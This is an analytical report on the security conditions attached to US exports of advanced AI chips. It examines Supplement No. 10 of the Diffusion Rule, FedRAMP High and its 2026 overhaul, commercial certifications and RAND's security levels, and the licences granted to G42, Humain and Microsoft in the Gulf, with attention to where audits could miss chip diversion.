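The operator must plan how to vet everyone who can enter the data center or use its systems. Stricter rules apply to people who may move around the site without an escort. The operator must check them against US sanctions lists and should exclude anyone who has worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on a US restricted list. People who have worked for other companies headquartered in those places remain eligible but need extra vetting for ties or obligations that could lead them to act for such a company.

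The exclusion has no time limit, so someone who taught at a Chinese state school 20 years ago has arguably worked for a D:5 government. Russia is also in D:5, and BIS did not specify whether compulsory military service counts as employment. A firm in Johor that recruits engineers from across Asia would probably have met such cases often, and it had no guidance on them.

As written, the exclusions apply only to unescorted access to the data center, so they also miss some of the people with the most power. An administrator who manages the servers remotely and never visits is subject only to the general vetting plan.

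An auditor could test all this by picking 50 names at random from the door-badge log and asking for each person's vetting file. The badge log is a better starting point than the personnel list, which may leave out cleaners, electricians and other contractors. The clause also requires an insider-threat program based on a CISA guide. To check the program, the auditor could ask what concerns staff had reported in the past year and what managers did about them. If a site with 300 workers had no reports, the program was probably idle.

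### Owners, lenders and partners

Clause 13 deals with people who could gain access by giving orders rather than breaking in. It borrows the foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) test from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries must have no FOCI factors related to Macau or a D:5 country. Assessors would also consider the firm's finances, since a firm short of money is easier to buy or bribe, as well as counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners, any history of unauthorized technology transfer, and security agreements between the governments involved.

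The Pentagon can accept measures that reduce foreign influence over a US contractor, such as a board that keeps the foreign owner out of sensitive decisions. Clause 13 has no similar provision, so if it is read literally, one worrying factor is enough for a company to fail.

Clause 3 requires the operator to report equity stakes held by companies from Macau or D:5 countries and by sanctioned parties, as well as debts to them under similar arrangements. It exempts stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever is lower, but only if the operator's shares trade mainly on an exchange in an allied country. For such a company worth $20 billion, 1 percent would be $200 million, so the $1 million limit applies and the company has to report any of these holders with 0.005 percent of its shares. Few listed companies know their shareholders in that much detail. A firm listed in Kuala Lumpur would have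 to report every such stake, because Malaysia is not on the allied list.

Clause 2 requires the whole corporate group to be free of ties, including research agreements and joint activities, to military and military-intelligence end users as the EAR define them. An auditor can't prove that no tie exists, but can search share registers, directors' other jobs, loan agreements and the co-authors on the group's published research. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* separately requires applicants to list every name that the candidate uses, which gives the search a starting point.

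### Suppliers, shipping and disposal

Equipment can be dangerous if its maker has left a way in. Clause 3 requires an operator to show that it has eliminated its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It must show the same for equipment and services on the Federal Communications Commission's list of suppliers it considers a security risk, which includes Huawei. An auditor could check the purchase records and then scan the network, because each device's address normally contains a code for its manufacturer. The clause also binds foreign operators to the US rules on outbound investment as if they were American. Those rules prohibit some investments in Chinese technology and require investors to notify the US government of others. The Johor firm would have had to send its notifications to BIS. Operators must also tell the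 US government about joint ventures with D:5 companies.

Clause 16 covers shipping to the site, when freight companies and warehouse workers handle the chips. The operator and the chip seller must agree on a shipping plan with approved carriers, a record of who held the goods at each stage, anti-theft measures and a count on arrival. An auditor can compare that count with the seller's packing list. This is one of the few checks in the standard that uses records from two companies, so a false entry by the operator alone would show up.

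If chips disappear or show signs of tampering, the operator has 30 days to report it to the US government. Chips are small and valuable, and 30 days is long enough for thieves to move a pallet of them across two borders.

Clause 17 requires verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of chips, so that chips the operator has written off are not reused elsewhere. BIS did not specify what would count as verification. A recycler's certificate listing each chip's serial number, or proof that the manufacturer took the chips back, would be reasonable evidence.

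Disposal deserves more attention than the standard's one sentence on it, because a dishonest operator can sell working chips and report them as broken. If 3 percent of the Johor firm's 10,000 chips fail in a year, it has 300 real failures. If it also sold 200 working chips, it could report 500 failures, and a count of the chips in its racks would match its books. An auditor can catch the false entries only by tracing all 500 chips and finding that 200 have no disposal records.

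### Reports, records and audits

Clause 10 requires a complete count of the chips at each facility twice a year, covering those the operator bought, received, moved and installed. The operator must also report its total computing power and list any chips that failed or were stolen, lost, damaged, relocated or resold.

Clause 10 appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its detailed count of installed chips excludes data centers in Macau, D:5 countries and "countries not listed" among the close allies. Malaysia is not on that list, so read literally, the clause would have required a detailed count for Denmark but not for Johor, where the risk is higher. BIS almost certainly meant to include countries like Malaysia, because the clause begins by calling for a complete accounting and the separate report on total computing power covers them. But a company that wanted to hide chips there could have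 argued that the detailed count did not apply.

The timetable, with a few smaller duties, was as follows.

| Duty | Timing | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor attests to the NIST controls | Every year | 14 |
| Operator reports its chips to BIS | Each 1 February and 1 August | 10 |
| Operator reports theft, loss or tampering in shipping | Within 30 days | 16 |
| Operator reports that it has failed to meet a requirement | At any time, with no stated deadline | 11 |
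| Universal VEU gives notice before moving chips between countries | 60 days ahead | 5 |
| Operator keeps its records | For five years | 11 |
| BIS audits records and facilities | No fixed interval | 11 |

Universal VEUs also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center, according to Hogan Lovells. Under clause 19, an operator that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, lose access to future chips and face other penalties under US law.

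The annual attestation is the only outside check on a fixed schedule. The assessor, a 3PAO that has already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High, must attest only to "the above NIST 800-53 requirements". That leaves out the rules on windows, patrols, seizure and tampering, which come later in clause 14, as well as the chip count in clause 10, the NSA guidance in clause 15 and the exclusions for staff in clause 18. An assessor could therefore have followed the rules and signed a clean attestation every year without counting the chips.

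Everything outside the attestation depended on the operator's own monitoring and on audits by BIS, which could demand records through an end-use check or otherwise. BIS did not have to audit at set intervals, so an operator in its third year could have had three clean attestations and six chip reports on file without a visit from a US official.

### Whether anyone was ever assessed

Almost certainly, no operator was ever assessed under clauses 14, 15 or 18. The Bureau of Industry and Security had delayed those clauses until 15 January 2026, and it stopped enforcing the rule eight months before that date. After that, no operator had a legal reason to pay for an assessment.

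An operator could in theory have won approval earlier. The government had prepared for applications. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, set out new codes for shipments to universal and national VEUs. But the same notice describes an "intensive application process" with review by several agencies, and only four months passed between the rule's release and the decision not to enforce it. BIS would also have had to publish each approved company's name and data center addresses in the EAR. Its list of approved companies had no data center operators in October 2024, just after the program began, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024).

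Some large cloud companies surely met many of the requirements for other reasons, since they already sell to the US government. This is evidence that parts of the standard are achievable, but not that the whole standard is. Nobody knows what an assessor would have charged to test a site in Johor against it, or how often sites would have failed.

### Objections on cost and feasibility

The docket record in BIS (2025) lists 67 public comments on the rule. Two days before the comment period closed, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule. It never issued a final version, in which an agency normally answers criticisms point by point. BIS called the whole rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement quoted in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. Kharon, a company that studies sanctions risk, reports that BIS also called the requirements burdensome.

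The complaint about cost is weak for large sites. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the Johor firm would spend $300 million on chips alone. A two-person patrol around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or about nine full-time guards. Software controls and outside assessors cost more than guards, but still much less than the hardware. BIS had also already addressed part of the complaint by giving operators a year to prepare for the three most demanding clauses.

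Small buyers could not have spread the cost so easily, but most would not have needed VEU status. The same rule let a single buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. That is almost 1,800 chips at 15,000 TPP each, so a university that wanted 500 for weather research could have ignored Supplement No. 10. This licence exception relied on the buyer's statement of how much it had already received, and CSIS points out that a buyer who had used up the allowance could order more through another company.

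CSIS raises two further drawbacks for operators outside the allied countries, which would have to disclose trade secrets to the US government and put their business ties with China at risk. The legal limits on releasing information from licence applications partly address the first concern, though a firm may reasonably hesitate to give a foreign government its customer list. The loss of Chinese business was more or less the purpose of clauses 3 and 13. A Malaysian operator whose bank, network supplier and largest customer were all Chinese would have had to restructure its business to qualify, and might well have decided the chips were not worth the effort.

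The standard's absolute wording deserves more criticism. An honest firm could fail over a minor detail if it must follow all best practices, eliminate dependencies and have no foreign influence factors. BIS could have fixed much of this with guidance, such as a list of NSA practices that an assessor must test, or a ten-year limit on past employment. Clause 14 already allows some flexibility by requiring compliance in a form "certified as appropriate" for the conditions. BIS dropped the rule before anyone had to write that guidance.

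The most serious objection, raised by CSIS, is that BIS may lack the capacity to enforce the rule, which relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. The annual attestation has private firms check passwords, access rights and network defenses at the operators' expense, but the rule left chips and customers to BIS. In the Johor firm's case, someone at the agency would have had to read the August report, notice that 500 failures was a lot for one site, and arrange a visit.

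## FedRAMP High as the security baseline

Clause 14 of Supplement No. 10 took its baseline from FedRAMP High, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for cloud services that US agencies use. GSA has rewritten much of the program since BIS cited it, so this section describes the older process first.

### From impact level to authorization

In January 2025, a cloud company seeking FedRAMP approval began by using FIPS 199, a federal standard, to rate the harm that would follow if the information it would hold were leaked, altered, or unavailable. Each of the three ratings is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, or high for severe or catastrophic harm, such as loss of life. The highest rating sets the level for the whole system. A system that dispatches ambulances is therefore high even if it holds nothing secret, because people could die if it became unavailable.

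The level determines the baseline, a list of controls from NIST SP 800-53. That catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as PE for physical and environmental protection. An enhancement adds to a control and is numbered in parentheses, so PE-3(3) is the third enhancement of PE-3. The High baseline had 410 controls and enhancements from 18 families, compared with 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low.

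Many of the NIST controls let the company set certain values, such as how often it must review a list. FedRAMP used to set most of these values itself so that every provider met the same requirements.

The company then wrote a system security plan, often hundreds of pages long, that explained how it met each control, and hired a 3PAO to test the controls. To become a 3PAO, a firm had to show the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, a private body, that it met ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. FedRAMP then had to recognize the firm. Assessors read documents, interviewed staff and tested the controls, following NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A. Weaknesses the company had not fixed went onto a schedule of repairs.

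Approval came from an agency that wanted the service, not from the assessor. An official there read the file and signed an authorization to operate, which accepted the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The FedRAMP office also reviewed the file and listed the service so that other agencies could reuse the work. After that, the company sent its agency customers vulnerability scans and an updated inventory and repair schedule every month. A 3PAO tested a core set of controls and some of the rest each year.

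Each of these steps is designed for an agency that will read the results. FedRAMP describes its main responsibility as giving agencies the information they need to keep deciding about services they already use. The Johor firm has no US agency customers, so it could not have obtained an authorization. BIS instead asked for compliance and a yearly 3PAO attestation, which the firm only had to make available to BIS. This arrangement keeps the testing, but no agency official formally accepts the risk and no agency customers receive monthly reports.

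### One control in detail: physical access

Every FedRAMP baseline includes PE-3, the control for physical access. According to FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, PE-3 requires a provider to verify each person's authorization before letting them in, control entrances and exits, log who passes through them, escort visitors, and keep track of keys and combinations.

myctrl.tools' *PE-3 Physical Access Control*, an unofficial reference that FedRAMP's own pages link to, lists the older FedRAMP values for the details this control leaves open. Providers needed both access devices and guards at the doors. They had to escort visitors at all times in the restricted area and check their keys and badge readers at least once a year.

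An assessor in Johor would probably start with a diagram of every entrance and security zone, then ask for the list of locks and readers, the access logs for the past 90 days, and the violations of the past six months with the firm's response to each. These are all common requests, according to myctrl.tools. Assessors also ask how the site stops tailgating, where one person follows another through a door on a single badge, and a careful assessor would test this by trying it. They could also check whether the badges of people who left the company in the spring still open any doors.

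Suppose a manager sells ten servers four months after the last assessment, and the buyer's truck collects them at night. The driver signs in and has an escort, and the door log is complete, so the facility satisfies PE-3. The next assessment is eight months away, and an assessor who asks for 90 days of logs will not see the entry.

### Custody of chips

Some controls in the High baseline deal with hardware. PE-16, which is in every FedRAMP baseline, requires the provider to authorize, control and record components that enter or leave the building. If a manager sold ten servers from the data center, the provider should have a PE-16 record of their removal, and a missing record would be an audit finding. But the provider decides which types of component PE-16 covers, and the manager who sold the servers may also be the one who authorizes removals.

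CM-8, the inventory control, is more promising. It requires a complete and accurate inventory without duplicates. In FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, the strictest baseline adds automated upkeep, named people responsible for the components, and an update whenever a component is installed or removed. The older High baseline also required the provider to review its inventory at least monthly, according to *CM-8 System Component Inventory (L)(M)(H)*, a copy of the control published by the software vendor Cloudaware.

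Supplement No. 10 required a chip report only twice a year, so a site that met both duties would have had records of 12 inventory reviews a year in its own files. An official who read them could have dated a loss to within a month if the inventory was honest and detailed enough. CM-8 requires only the detail that the provider considers necessary for tracking, and an inventory that lists only whole servers would not show that eight chips had been removed from one of them.

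The baseline also requires automated detection of unauthorized components, such as a strange device on the network, under CM-8(3), but it has no equivalent requirement for authorized components that go missing. This is sensible when the concern is a rogue device leaking federal data, but chip diversion involves the removal of authorized hardware.

MP-6, the media disposal control, requires the provider to wipe or destroy storage media before discarding or reusing them. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a chip on its way to a dealer carries little or no data. A provider can therefore comply with MP-6 without knowing where the chip went.

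NIST's catalogue does contain better tools for custody:

| Control | What it requires | In any FedRAMP baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3(2) | Checks at the perimeter for removal of components | No |
| PE-3(5) | Technology that detects or prevents tampering with hardware | No |
| PE-6(3) | Video surveillance, with recordings kept and reviewed | No |
| PE-20 | Tracking of the location and movement of assets | No |
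| CM-8(8) | Automated tracking of components by geographic location | No |

The strictest baseline includes 26 of the 51 controls and enhancements in the physical family, and 12 of those 26 concern power, lighting, fire, temperature or water. BIS wrote its own language on tampering elsewhere in clause 14. It could have added the other four controls by listing their numbers.

The baseline is even weaker on unauthorized use. Its identification controls verify that a user is the account holder, but none of them checks who owns the user's employer or whether US law bars that employer from access. FedRAMP didn't need such checks because it was designed for US agencies as customers.

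### The nine controls that BIS added

BIS listed nine more controls by number. Two of them, which require round-the-clock guards and attempts to break into the building, relate to custody. For the guards, PE-3(3) lets the operator define which access points they control, so the operator could leave out a loading bay. NIST's text for the break-in tests, reproduced in *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, also lets the organization set how often they happen and choose whether to announce them.

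Another, IR-4(14), requires a security operations center, a team that watches for incidents. Four others are ordinary good practice: access rights based on a person's role, practical exercises in security training, limits on who may install software, and a proper budget for security.

The last two, PS-7 and CM-7(4), add almost nothing to the High baseline. PS-7 sets security requirements for contractors' staff and is already in FedRAMP's Low, Moderate and High baselines. CM-7(4) requires the operator to allow all software except programs on a banned list, while the High baseline already includes CM-7(5), which requires the operator to ban all software except programs on an approved list. An operator can't literally follow both policies on the same machine, so an assessor would presumably accept the stricter one.

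The mismatch suggests that officials copied the nine from somewhere else. They may have used the Defense Department's requirements for its own cloud suppliers, since myctrl.tools' *CA — Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* lists the break-in tests only at the department's two highest levels. This is a guess, but officials also drew on a Defense Department building manual for clause 14.

### The change to automated evidence

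Two months after BIS published Supplement No. 10, GSA announced a new direction for FedRAMP, which became FedRAMP 20x. Under 20x, providers submit measured results, called Key Security Indicators, instead of the written descriptions they used to provide. For example, a company that might once have explained in three paragraphs how it closes unused accounts would now run a script that finds them and supply the results over time.

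The 20x route became generally available with the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect on 4 July 2026. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, authorizations are now called certifications, and Classes A to D, with D the strictest, replace the impact levels. A "Certification Package Overview" and a "Security Decision Record" replace the security plan. A list of "Accepted Weaknesses" replaces the repair schedule, because providers had mostly used the schedule to tolerate weaknesses for long periods.

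According to FedRAMP (2026), a 20x Class D provider will need at least four automated methods of checking each indicator and 18 months of past results for each. Class C requires two methods and six months of results.

FedRAMP is also changing its reporting rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), describes quarterly reports and a 15-minute deadline for some incident notices. Supplement No. 10, by comparison, gave an operator 30 days to report stolen chips. Rojas's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* (2026) explains that providers must also replace monthly vulnerability scanning with continuous detection and response by 7 December 2026.

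Rojas, who works for the compliance firm Coalfire, reports that critics worry automation will become another form of box-checking, with agencies swamped by accurate alerts that nobody has time to rank. The same could happen at BIS, which would need staff to read the data.

Still, the method would suit a chip inventory better than FedRAMP's old paperwork did. A server's management software can list the serial numbers of its chips. A rule could require every server to send that list to BIS each hour, so a missing chip would show up the same day. The operator would control the machines that send the data and could forge it, but forging consistent hourly records for 18 months is harder than filling in a false form twice a year.

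The older route, which FedRAMP calls Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, remains open for now. In its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), FedRAMP also announced that it was removing most of the values it had set for the blanks in NIST's controls, so providers will choose and document their own.

FedRAMP argues that a minimum turns into a maximum. If a rule requires a task every 30 days, providers aim for 30 days, even those whose commercial service already does it daily. That is a fair point about cloud companies, which compete for customers who can compare their security, but it applies poorly to chip custody. The Johor firm's customers don't care how often it counts its chips, and BIS, which does, isn't a customer. If the firm could choose its own interval, it would have good reason to choose a long one, so an export rule needs to specify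 the interval.

### What a citation of FedRAMP High now means

BIS cited FedRAMP High without naming an edition or a date. Supplement No. 10 is almost certainly gone, but a licence or future rule with the same wording would have several problems.

The new name is the smallest of the changes. Schellman, an assessment firm, points out that the 2026 rules contain no table that converts the old levels into the new classes. But FedRAMP has itself written "Class D (High)", so it is fairly safe to treat High as Class D.

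A bigger problem is that the baseline's content has changed. In January 2025, FedRAMP High required a monthly inventory review and both guards and access control devices at the doors. The current control text specifies neither, so an operator could review its inventory yearly and rely on badge readers alone. Whether that complies is unclear, because BIS and the operator could each plausibly argue their side: BIS that the rule fixed the January 2025 requirements, and the operator that it follows the program as it stands.

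A rule that required an actual certificate would work less well, because a foreign data center might be unable to get one. As of early November 2026, no service had a 20x certificate at Class D (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). FedRAMP has since delayed its Class D pilot to January 2027 (Lazarus Alliance, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open*).

The 20x route has also been limited to services that run on someone else's certified cloud. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposes that the 2027 rules extend it to "self-hosted" services, whose providers are responsible for their own physical infrastructure, as the Johor firm is.

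The remaining option is Rev5. Its temporary routes for companies without a sponsoring agency cover only Classes B and C, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), so a company seeking Class D still needs a sponsor. FedRAMP will stop accepting any new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certificates last until at least the end of 2028, and FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* gives 31 December 2028 as the latest expiry date for everything in the 2026 rules.

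BIS asked for a 3PAO attestation, which avoids the need for a certificate but still requires assessors who know the old baseline. Those assessors will become scarcer as their other clients move to 20x. BIS could avoid most of this by citing a dated edition and writing the values that matter for chips into its own text.

### Speed and quality of the assessments

FedRAMP has long had a reputation for slowness, which it acknowledges. FedRAMP (2025) reported authorizing about 350 services in 13 years, or roughly 27 a year, with waits of more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Members of Congress from both parties complained. Representative Nancy Mace said in September 2024 that GSA had created a bottleneck by closing one approval route before it had a replacement.

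GSA (2025) replied in August that it had cut authorizations to about five weeks, though that figure probably leaves out the months a company spends preparing. The new route, 20x, was also slow to start. Will reports that more than 17 months passed between its announcement and its first entry-level certificate. The first full Class C certificate went to the AI company Perplexity in the autumn of 2026, with nearly 100 products in the queue behind it. A chip buyer can tolerate a five-week wait, but a year's wait would be expensive for a firm with $300 million of chips on order, since newer models may be on sale before those chips are running.

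There is less published evidence on quality. In December 2019 the GAO found that FedRAMP's guidance was not always clear and that its process for monitoring the state of providers' controls was limited. In the 20x pilots, assessors liked working closely with providers but, as FedRAMP acknowledged, did not know how deep or broad their tests should be. That is a serious gap in a program that exists to provide assurance, although pilots are meant to find such gaps.

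The most instructive case for chip controls is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, which ProPublica reported in July 2025. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department did not mention the engineers' location. Microsoft said it had followed government requirements, and it stopped using China-based engineers for that work.

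In the spring of 2026, FedRAMP proposed that providers document any nationality requirements for outside staff, citing unnamed "recent events" that probably included this one.

Assessors generally test what a plan describes, so they may miss what the company leaves out. If a plan for the Johor site didn't mention a second warehouse, a 3PAO could test every listed control without learning that the warehouse existed.

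### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and RAND's security levels

Many data centers outside the United States already hold commercial certificates, and an export rule could accept those in place of FedRAMP High.

| Scheme | What the examiner compares the site with | Who examines | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High, older process | 410 controls and enhancements that FedRAMP selected | 3PAO, then a US agency | Yearly test, monthly reports |
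| ISO 27001 | A management system and controls that the company selects | Accredited certification body | Three-year certificate, yearly visits |
| SOC 2 Type II | General criteria from the US accounting profession | Accounting firm | Covers a period, often 6 or 12 months |
| RAND's security levels | Attackers of increasing ability | Nobody; they are a yardstick | None |

ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a working system for managing information security. The company defines the system's scope and justifies which of the standard's 93 reference controls apply. A genuine certificate can therefore cover only the head office, so BIS would have to read the scope statement first.

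SOC 2 Type II reports would be useful for export control because accountants test whether controls worked throughout a period. If a site removed 300 components during the year, the accountants might pick 25 of the removals at random and ask for the approval behind each one. This covers the months between visits, which an inspection of the building cannot do. However, the accountants sample from the company's own list of removals, so a secret sale would be missing from it.

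FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 Type II report as a starting point for Class A, its entry level, but ISO 27001 is not on its list of accepted frameworks. For data center buildings, FedRAMP plans to reuse widely held commercial certificates where it can. Doing so would narrow the gap between what Class D requires and what a good commercial data center can already document, at least for physical security.

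RAND, a US research organization, took a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues. Its five security levels rank defenses by the attacker they could probably withstand:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The standard operations of leading state intelligence services and similar institutions.
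5. The top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

An operator using the scale has to decide which attackers it is trying to stop, a question it can skip when working from a list of controls. FedRAMP High does not map exactly onto the scale. A site that followed the baseline well would probably defeat opportunistic attackers and some criminal groups, but it would be rash to expect it to hold off a determined state.

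RAND designed the levels to protect model weights, and assumed at every level that the operator wants to keep attackers out. Level 3 covers insiders, but only employees who betray the company. If the Johor firm's directors decide to sell 200 chips, a site at level 5 could lose them as easily as one at level 1. To catch the directors, BIS would need records the directors don't control, such as the chip seller's shipping list or the repair claims the manufacturer has received.

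## Security terms in the licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Several operators have received chips under security terms that US officials set case by case, though none ever worked under Supplement No. 10. The best-known cases are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to either country before the Diffusion Rule.

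The two local companies central to these cases are G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

### Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42

Under US pressure, G42 began to remove its Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Semafor reports that G42 broke with Chinese firms in November 2023. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024.

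The investment came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2025) calls the contract binding and says it consulted the US and UAE governments and members of Congress from both parties while drafting it. The contract commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identity.

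That list covers roughly the same topics as Supplement No. 10, but Microsoft has described only the topics. Its account gives no number of chips, names no inspector and mentions no penalty for a breach.

Microsoft and G42 are responsible for enforcing their own contract. Microsoft might be slow to accuse G42 of a breach because it owns part of the company, in which it invested $1.5 billion. But Microsoft also needs BIS's goodwill for its own sites, and a scandal at G42 would put that at risk. It is hard to tell which motive is stronger without knowing what the contract lets Microsoft inspect.

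One advantage of a contract over a licence is that it can stay in force when US export rules change, as they did for G42 in July 2026.

### Promises between governments in May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, days after his administration announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule. The US and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE, and US officials spoke of sending hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed.

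The White House said the UAE would take "stringent measures" to prevent diversion and control who could use the technology, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The measures were not public. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that the administration had not yet decided some of the crucial terms.

A host government can, for example, search cargo at the port or prosecute a smuggler, which a data-center operator can't do. These powers matter in the UAE. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China through the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore.

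The promise is less useful if the suspect is G42, because a US official with a complaint about the company would be taking it to a government whose national security adviser is the company's chairman. The UAE might still act, since its access to American technology depends on Washington's trust. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that when Washington raises concerns about dealings with China, "the UAE has worked to address those concerns" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The report of his testimony includes no example, so it shows that a channel for complaints exists but not how well it works.

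Licences were slow to follow. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US had approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to make reciprocal investments in the US. The terms therefore included investment as well as whatever the two sides had agreed on security.

### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft has disclosed more about its chips than any other company in these cases. Licences from the Biden administration let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved a further 60,400 A100 equivalents, in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300.

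An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the second batch has about 300 million TPP, twice that of the 10,000 chips in the Johor example. An "equivalent" measures computing power, and one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s. An inspector would need to know how many GB300s Microsoft may import, and the company has not said.

Microsoft uses the chips in its own UAE data centers to run AI models for customers. It describes the conditions of the 2024 licences as strong and those of the 2025 licences as "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company's work to meet cyber and physical security requirements would help other American cloud companies expand in the UAE. Other companies could learn from that work only if Microsoft or BIS told them what the requirements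 were.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized direct sales to the two Gulf companies. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

The figure of 35,000 is ambiguous because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two AI processors, so it could mean 70,000 processors. Reuters, in a report carried by the radio station KFGO, put the value of each approval at about $1 billion, or roughly $28,600 a chip if there are 35,000. That is close to the price of a single processor, so 35,000 processors is more likely.

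The same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as Commerce had approved. It was also planning a data center with Elon Musk's company xAI. In the UAE, G42 was building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Nvidia and others. Responsibility for security is harder to assign at a site like this than at one of Microsoft's, because one company builds it and another uses the computing power.

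*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS was still "engaging" with both companies about the requirements and would monitor their compliance, so the details may have been unsettled when Commerce announced the approvals. The statement gave no inspection schedule or penalty for a breach, though the general penalties of US export law apply to any licence.

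Humain, like G42, has promised to divest from China, according to the American Security Project, a US think tank. Divesting would reduce one source of Chinese influence, but it has little to do with who rents the chips.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 has published a description of its security system, the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says it developed the system in close coordination with the US and UAE governments and under their guidance. The system includes physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and separation of the regulated chips from other systems.

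Semafor, relying partly on a company spokesperson, reports that the servers are physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so an attacker who takes over a camera can't use it to reach the servers. It also reports that all the hardware comes from Western countries and that G42 monitors the computing load in real time, partly to notice if a customer might be training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

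G42 also bars Chinese nationals from working at the data centers. Supplement No. 10 excluded people by employment history, so the two rules exclude different people. G42's rule would exclude a Chinese engineer who has never worked for the state but admit a Malaysian who spent ten years at a Chinese ministry.

Most of these measures would help against outside attackers and recruited insiders. The load monitoring could also help detect some kinds of unauthorized use, but G42 collects the data and decides what counts as an anomaly.

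In February 2026, G42 announced plans to add an Assurance Compute Framework, which would show continuously and verifiably where the regulated chips are, who controls them and what they are used for. G42 also intends to track use cryptographically, down to individual tokens. It has not explained how this would work, and even if it did work, a record of tokens would not identify a customer's parent company.

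Helberg praised the plan to Congress within days and said it "could" give US officials complete transparency about G42's clusters. He also called it a voluntary pilot. If G42 stopped sending the data, it would break a promise but might not violate any legal duty.

G42's November 2025 press release, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, describes the existing environment as approved under BIS guidelines. BIS must have reviewed it in some form before licensing exports, but reviewing a design is different from testing whether it works in daily operation. G42's public descriptions name no independent assessor and include no results. They describe the controls only as "aligned with" the principles of NIST SP 800-53, which an assessor would struggle to test without specific requirements, such as keeping a door log.

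G42 may well have commissioned assessments that it keeps private, as most companies do. Until it names an assessor and the scope of the work, outsiders have only G42's description of itself, supported by the fact that two US administrations were willing to license chips to it.

### The end of the UAE licences in July 2026

The conditions for G42 lasted less than eight months. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and let some recipients there receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these recipients as UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, with their subsidiaries. All other recipients in the country still need a licence.

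The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and no security, reporting or inspection terms for the listed companies. Licence conditions generally lapse under the EAR once the same buyer could receive the same item without a licence, so the change probably also released G42 and Microsoft from their earlier conditions. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, and add that limits on remote access from China ended too, because they were licence conditions.

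Diversion remains illegal. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 would need a licence to pass servers to a dealer in Dubai. The EAR's bans on certain military uses and blacklisted users also still apply. But an inspector would have little to start from, because BIS entered "reserved" in the list's address column for G42 and Core42.

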